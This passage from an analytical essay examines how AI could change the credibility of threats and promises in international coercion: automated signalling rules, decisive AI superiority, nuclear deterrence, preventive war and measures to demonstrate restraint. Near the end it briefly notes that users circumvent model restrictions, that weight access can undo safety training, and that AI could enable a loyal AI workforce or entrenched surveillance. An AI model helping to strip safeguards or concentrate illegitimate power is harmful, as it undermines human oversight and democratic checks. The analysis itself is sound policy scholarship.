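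### Automating the signal instead

Sawada and colleagues propose a much less dangerous use of automation. In their model, a defender wants to deter a challenger from taking something the defender holds. Before the defender knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits, through a law or an algorithm, to a rule for signalling its resolve. The rule specifies which costly action, such as a military exercise, the defender will take once it knows how resolved it is. The defender remains free to fight or back down.

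Suppose that a territory is worth 40 to an unresolved defender, which would lose 50 by fighting for it, and that half of all challengers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. An unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would keep the territory half the time, an average gain of 20. Without a rule, a resolved defender therefore has to give up 20 to prove that it is not bluffing. With a binding rule, an unresolved defender cannot copy the signal, however small the sacrifice, so the resolved defender can make the smallest sacrifice that challengers will notice, which might be 1.

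The rule can even turn a costly signal into a sign of weakness. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the defender will be resolved. A rule that makes it spend 1 on an exercise when it is resolved costs 0.8 on average. A rule that makes it spend 1 only when it is unresolved costs 0.2, and challengers learn just as much, because they can infer that the defender will not fight if it holds an exercise and will fight if it doesn't. The defender saves money by attaching the costly action to whichever level of resolve is less likely.

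A large enough audience cost is still better for the defender than the signalling rule. In the example, a bluffing defender keeps 40 half the time and incurs the audience cost the other half. An audience cost slightly above 40 therefore stops the bluffing, and no defender ever incurs it. But if the largest audience cost a leader can create is 10, unresolved defenders will bluff, and some challengers will test a defender that turns out to be resolved, which leads to war. The signalling rule then makes the defender better off and war less likely.

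The proposal could therefore matter most if the critics are right that audience costs are usually small. It is less clear how a government would carry it out. The United States already has a system of alert levels, DEFCON, that links threats to planned military measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert that day because the Soviets would take it as a sign, even though the alert was using up many spare parts. A binding rule would have prevented McNamara and his colleagues from choosing what to signal as the crisis went on.

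Applying a rule also requires some way to determine how resolved the government is. A law can refer to an invasion or a treaty, but a president's willingness to fight may be known only to the president, who could misreport it. The government would be especially tempted to break the rule when it required revealing its weakness publicly. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a government that can alter its plan or interfere with the algorithm to later research.

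### Democracies and weaker targets

The Estonian scenario differs from a democracy threatening a weaker state because it involves an autocrat threatening a nuclear-armed alliance, and carrying out that threat could be suicidal. A strong democracy that threatens to bomb a weak state may find the attack expensive or unpopular, but its leaders could rationally order it. Some weak targets, including Iraq in February 1991, have rejected the demands even though they had every reason to believe the threat. Automating the threat would not have changed their minds, and the risk of an accidental attack would have given them less reason to comply.

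Compellent threats are also harder to automate. A sensor can detect a missile launch, but somebody has to judge whether a government has given up a weapons programme or is stalling. A machine set to enforce President Trump's first deadline for reopening the Strait of Hormuz would have made that threat more believable. But if Iran had still refused, the machine would have bombed Iran's power plants two weeks before the two sides agreed to a ceasefire.

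Democracies may be less inclined to automate their threats. Horowitz argues that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and that states are less likely to take risks with AI if they are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Autocrats have an additional reason to automate because they often distrust their own soldiers. Schwartz and Horowitz think this distrust could also make an autocrat's claim to have automated a threat more believable. If so, automation would help some of the personalist dictators who, according to Weeks, have trouble generating audience costs.

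The signalling rule is better suited to democracies. Sawada and colleagues suggest that a country with a strong rule of law could pass a statute requiring its agencies to take certain actions. But their model is about deterring an attack, so it does not show that such a rule would help a state compel a weaker one to give something up.

The United States, Britain, France and China have made some commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. An American president who claimed to have automated a nuclear threat would be breaking a public commitment, so a target might doubt the claim. These commitments do not cover conventional weapons, which a democracy is far more likely to use against a weak state. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might make conventional threats more credible too, but they have not tested this.

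More recent talks between the United States and China went beyond nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

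Udinmwen (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement rules out automated threats if a person must approve every attack, but if a person only has to switch the system on, a leader could still use it to commit to carrying out a threat.

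## Threats and promises by a democracy with decisive AI superiority

Governments facing American threats have often doubted both that the United States would fight and that it would stop making demands if they complied. A large enough lead in artificial intelligence could remove the first doubt and make the second much worse.

The extreme case of AI superiority is a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), following a forthcoming paper by Coates, defines this as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The United States' nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not meet this definition, because it ended when the Soviet Union built its own weapons.

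### How AI might produce such an advantage

Most accounts start with AI systems that can do AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The result could be superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

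*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves this quickly. Suppose the leader's AI systems take over the research three months before its rival's do. If they work at ten times the usual pace, the leader makes two and a half years' worth of progress in that time, instead of three months' worth.

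There may also be no single step that gives the leader control. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that progress may be too continuous for any one improvement to let a state dominate a rival just behind it.

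The leader would also have to turn better AI into military power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies but could not stop nuclear retaliation. It might have a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by tracking every submarine or shooting down every missile.

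Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage over all other states. But most weak states have no nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance might be enough to coerce them.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state

James Fearon, who wrote the 1994 audience cost model, doubts that AI will let any country escape nuclear retaliation (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand.

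Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They identified three ways to prevent retaliation: destroy all the weapons, disable the communications needed to launch them, or intercept them in flight. Submarines are especially hard to destroy because they are quiet, they operate across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

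An attacker needs extraordinary reliability. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, there is still a 40% chance that at least one submarine survives. Raising the success rate to 99% for each submarine reduces this to about 10%. Few leaders would accept even that risk if a surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

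The defender would also respond, perhaps by using decoys, jamming sensors or keeping its submarines in waters it controls. Fearon argues that even perfect missile defence would not stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. According to Patell and Guest, Coates also concludes that AI is unlikely to give one state a decisive advantage, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

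Others think a large lead could overcome these obstacles. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that such a lead could weaken the near-certainty of retaliation that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate mobile launchers and submarines. They also worry about a "fog of war machine" that would confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. But Edward Geist expects such deception to preserve deterrence by helping the defender hide its weapons, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

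Much of this disagreement is about speed. A defender can build decoys and new submarines if it has several years, but perhaps not if its rival makes a decade of progress in one. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the conclusion. Fearon replies that even a brilliant design needs factories and trained forces, so it will almost always take time to put into use. This seems right for a fleet of drones or a missile shield, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which need little new hardware. Fearon does, however, expect states to disconnect their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

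The sceptics have the stronger case about countries with large, well-hidden arsenals and time to respond, but they do not claim that AI would leave other countries equally safe. Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective against states without nuclear weapons. He contrasts these states with North Korea, which the United States has failed to coerce into giving up its nuclear programme despite an enormous military and economic advantage. AI could therefore widen the difference in vulnerability between weak states that have nuclear weapons and those that don't.

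### Threats when war costs almost nothing

In the earlier one-round example, an unresolved challenger needed an audience cost above 0.3 to carry out its threat, because it would lose 0.3 by fighting. If the challenger can win with almost no losses, war is worth nearly 1 to it, the full value of the prize, while backing down is worth nothing. Even a challenger that cares little about the dispute would then fight, so the target believes the threat whether or not voters would punish a retreat.

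This assumes that the leader objects to war only because of the losses the challenger would suffer. A democratic government might still refuse to kill many foreigners over a minor dispute, and a target might count on that.

Suppose the target would now lose 3 by going to war instead of 1.5. It still loses 1 by conceding, plus whatever it expects to lose later, so it resists only if it expects later losses above 2. The target that earlier chose war over an expected loss of 1.6 from repeated demands would now concede.

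Limited demands should therefore succeed more often. A demand to close one weapons plant might succeed where a demand to disarm completely would fail. But a challenger that nobody can resist is free to keep making demands. If the target sees a 60% chance that conceding will lead to its subjugation, and it would lose a further 4 if subjugated, it expects to lose 3.4 by conceding and so prefers to fight.

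Even this may overstate the target's willingness to fight. If the challenger could subjugate the target whether it fought or not, a war would only add to the target's losses. The target's best chance to resist would be before the challenger gained its advantage. These conclusions follow from the example, and no historical case has tested them.

A partial lead, by contrast, might let a democracy carry out air strikes and cyberattacks with little sacrifice, while winning a war would still require a lot. Pfundstein Chamberlain has argued that threats of force are weak evidence of resolve when carrying them out would require little sacrifice. In the earlier example of such a threat, the target conceded only if it saw at least a 55% chance that air strikes would lead to a full war. If better weapons doubled its loss from the strikes, from 0.4 to 0.8, that threshold would fall to 29%. But a target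 that thinks the challenger is unwilling to go beyond strikes may put the chance at 20% and resist.

Further improvements could raise the target's loss from strikes alone above 1, its loss from conceding. The target would then concede even if it were sure that the challenger would never send an army. The challenger's limited resolve matters less as the damage it can do without an army increases.

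A partial lead could also make leaders overconfident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp intuitively, and that leaders who don't recognize this may rely on it too much in a crisis. If an AI system wrongly predicted that a target would surrender, a government could issue a threat it would otherwise have avoided.

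### Attacking before the advantage arrives

A rival that expects to be helpless once a democracy has decisive AI superiority has a reason to act before then. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China would each sabotage the other's AI projects rather than let it gain a strategic monopoly. The possible actions they describe escalate from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

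People have seriously considered attacking rising powers before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these examples do not show that an AI lead would cause a preventive war.

A weaker country's incentive to attack depends on how suddenly its rival's advantage would appear. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper of the same name by authors at OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) argues that a country falling gradually behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from a conflict than from remaining somewhat weaker. If the leader is about to gain an abrupt and decisive advantage, the weaker country has much more reason to take the risk.

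In Patell and Guest's model, a rival weighs its losses from a preventive war against its losses from being subjugated later. If it would lose 10 from the war and 100 from subjugation, it should attack when it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 10%. The rival could therefore have reason to attack even if it thinks the United States probably won't gain a decisive advantage and probably wouldn't misuse one.

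For example, the rival might see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of subjugation, so the rival attacks. If the United States could reduce the last estimate from 50% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 9% and the rival would wait.

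If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival has little reason to attack, because its weapons will continue to protect it. But Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and they may believe that an opponent is close to an advantage it could never achieve. The technical argument about nuclear deterrence therefore does not settle how likely an attack is, and researchers disagree widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette, which includes Mueller, at the low end.

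Most weak states could not destroy American data centres, so they pose less danger of preventive war. They could still look for a nuclear-armed protector or try to build weapons of mass destruction. Fearon expects AI to make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, and perhaps nuclear or radiological ones too. A democracy's growing AI superiority might therefore encourage weak states to acquire such weapons for protection.

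Mueller sorts the ways a state can avert an attack into protecting its AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rivals, for instance through transparency or by sharing technology. Threats to retaliate would be less credible against covert sabotage, since the victim might not know who was responsible. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues more broadly for restraint as an American grand strategy and criticizes Washington's habit of relying on military primacy and unilateral action. Patell and Guest address the narrower problem of how the United States could make other governments believe its promise not to use a decisive advantage to destroy them.

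### Why the promise would be hard to believe

Patell and Guest call an attack on another country's survival "trampling". To demonstrate restraint, the United States would have to convince rivals that it would not trample them even if it easily could. It could do this without giving up all its influence or forgoing powerful AI. It would be acting in its own interest, to protect Americans from a preventive war.

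Costly signals normally help with this kind of doubt, but a decisive advantage creates two difficulties. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that restrains the United States today may do little to restrain it once it is far more powerful. If AI makes the country enormously richer, for example, a fine that looks ruinous now could become trivial.

The second is the type shift problem. In most signalling models, a government is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. In reality, a government's leaders can be replaced or change their minds, perhaps especially when they find that nobody can stop them. In the example above, a rival should attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that the American government will be aggressive when the advantage arrives, even if it is certain that the present government is restrained.

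A public promise not to dominate weaker states could restrain the government if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. Suppose domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive government. It will keep its promise only if the penalty is at least 50. If the penalty is 30, it can make the promise, avoid a preventive war, and then break the promise for a net gain of 20.

When the penalty is at least 50, both restrained and aggressive governments make the promise and keep it. The rival does not learn which kind it faces, but it is safe with either. This resembles the earlier case in which an audience cost above 0.3 made every challenger willing to fight, except that here the penalty makes the government keep the peace.

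Voters may not impose a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. The experiments on presidents who joined a war after promising to stay out are consistent with this doubt, and so is the rise in support for overthrowing Maduro after the raid on Caracas. A quick, nearly bloodless victory over a disliked government might make a broken promise popular.

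Foreign governments would also find it harder to punish a state with a decisive advantage for breaking its word. They usually punish a state by distrusting it or refusing to cooperate with it later, but this one might no longer need their trust or cooperation.

Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) as evidence that such costs can make assurances credible. In May 2024, Takei gave 1,515 American adults a scenario set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Half the respondents also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The build-up was the same in both versions, so any difference in responses should come from the broken commitment.

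Learning of the broken commitment lowered by 18 percentage points the share of respondents who thought they would believe China's future promises. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. Respondents were not clearly less willing to work with either government.

The experiment shows that a country can lose credibility abroad by breaking a promise of peace. It did not measure whether voters punish their own leader for doing so, or whether the expected loss of credibility would stop a government from breaking its word. The smaller effect for Japan suggests that America's allies might forgive the United States for breaking a promise to a common rival. The respondents were also judging countries that would still need American cooperation, whereas a state with a decisive advantage might not need anyone's cooperation.

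Some penalty for breaking a promise would probably remain. Patell and Guest note that the United States might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling as a hated tyrant, and it would lose that option if it trampled other countries. They doubt that this alone would make a promise credible.

### Why spending money would not prove restraint

Sunk costs make a threat credible when a resolved state will give up more to win than an unresolved one. This logic doesn't carry over to a promise of restraint, because an aggressive government has the most to gain from being believed.

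Suppose the United States would lose 10 units in a preventive war. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to convince its rival not to attack. An aggressive government would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and later gain 50 from domination. A rival that sees the United States give up 8 cannot tell which kind of government it faces. If the United States had to give up more than 10, the restrained government would refuse before the aggressive one did.

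Ongoing costs have the same weakness if the government pays them whether or not it attacks. Patell and Guest show that neither kind of spending can separate restrained governments from aggressive ones in their model. To show restraint, a government has to risk losing something if it attacks, or make itself unable to attack.

### Putting assets at risk and limiting what AI can do

A government can create such a risk by putting assets in escrow, where an independent party holds them and returns them only if the government keeps its promise. An escrow worth more than 50 would restrain the aggressive government in the example, even if voters and allies did nothing. But if the assets were returned on a fixed date, the government could wait to recover them before attacking.

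Patell and Guest suggest AI chips as a partial solution. The United States could keep many chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might be able to leave them there indefinitely, since it could still use them.

It is unclear how many chips would be enough, because the gains from domination could come to far exceed their value. An aggressive United States might also recover the chips by force, although it would have to strike its main target and the host at the same time to stop the host from destroying them. Americans would also have to place some of their most valuable technology outside their own control.

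A second option is to give Congress more power over the use of force. If the president had to consult Congress before an attack, opponents could object publicly and the political penalty for breaking a promise might increase. A law requiring congressional approval would be a stronger constraint than one requiring consultation. But past administrations have found ways around existing limits. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which generally requires the president to end unauthorized hostilities within 60 days.

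AI could make it easier for presidents to use force without consulting Congress. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by automated weapons might involve no soldiers and end in an hour, so it might not meet that definition. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert operations or tell only a handful of its leaders, so Patell and Guest recommend tightening the rules for reporting those operations as well.

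A third option is to build the promise into the AI systems themselves. Developers could use model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave, to instruct American systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. At a minimum, this would signal what the government intends. If the systems reliably refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, the promise would no longer depend on voters or on the president's intentions.

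Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such refusals. Users often find ways around developers' restrictions, and someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of its training. Foreign governments would also have to know that the United States had no secret systems that lacked the same instructions. To find out, they might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the country, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

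The United States could instead avoid giving its AI systems dangerous capabilities, perhaps with limits built into the chips that run them. Patell and Guest warn that such limits may take several years to develop. An AI that cannot design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a less restricted successor. Rules that passed permanently from one generation of AI to the next might prevent this, but they could also make it impossible to correct a mistake.

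They also consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. These would use automation to commit a state to peace, unlike the automated launch systems discussed earlier, which would commit it to war. Like those systems, they are vulnerable to false signals, which could set them off or leave the country undefended. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a distant precedent. If one party formally complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

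Patell and Guest acknowledge that the more ambitious proposals are far outside normal national security policy. They think a package of measures could still be useful, because rivals will be uncertain about what AI can do and may expect to catch up. In the earlier calculation, the United States prevented a war by reducing one estimate from 50% to 30%, even though its rival never became sure that the promise was sincere.

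The proposals also leave weaker states open to coercion. A promise not to destroy a country does not rule out repeated demands for its oil, its bases or control of its trade, and could make those demands more effective. In the example where war costs the target 3, the target fought because it feared subjugation. If it trusts that it will survive, it may concede on almost everything else.

### Whether it would matter that the leader was a democracy

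Democracy would probably make little difference to the credibility of threats by a state with decisive AI superiority. If any government with that advantage could win a war with almost no losses, its target would not need to study its elections or opposition parties to know that it could act. Some voters might object to an unjust attack, but they would no longer have casualties, fuel prices or a long war as reasons to oppose it. This is an inference from the theory, and it would not hold for a state with only a partial lead.

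Democracy could matter more for promises than for threats. Legislators can refuse to authorize an attack, journalists can reveal preparations for one, and voters can remove a leader who seems dangerous. Patell and Guest make proposals on war powers with this potential in mind, and also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint. An autocrat who controls the courts, the press and the security services could discard similar rules more easily.

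But elections also make intentions less stable. Suppose each presidential election carries a 5% chance of producing a government that would trample rival states. The chance that at least one such government takes office is just under 10% over two elections and about 14% over three, which is high enough that the rival in the example would prefer to attack now. An autocrat may stay in power for decades, so foreigners have fewer successors to worry about, but there may be nobody to stop him if he changes his mind.

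Secrecy could weaken the other checks. New weapons designed by AI would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Defense Department's rules for protecting its most sensitive technology. For some of these programs, the defense secretary can restrict information to a few members and staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest propose ending this power for weapons derived from AI. They add that even announcing this change could alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were coming.

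An automated force would also need fewer people to go along with an attack. When a president sends an army abroad, officers and soldiers may refuse an illegal order or tell the press about it, and families may object to the deaths. Software and drones could remove much of that resistance.

The same technology could threaten democracy at home. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a political leader, military officer or head of an AI company might build an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps with control of robots and drones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Before trusting a democracy's promise, a rival would therefore have to consider whether the country would still be a democracy once it had the advantage.
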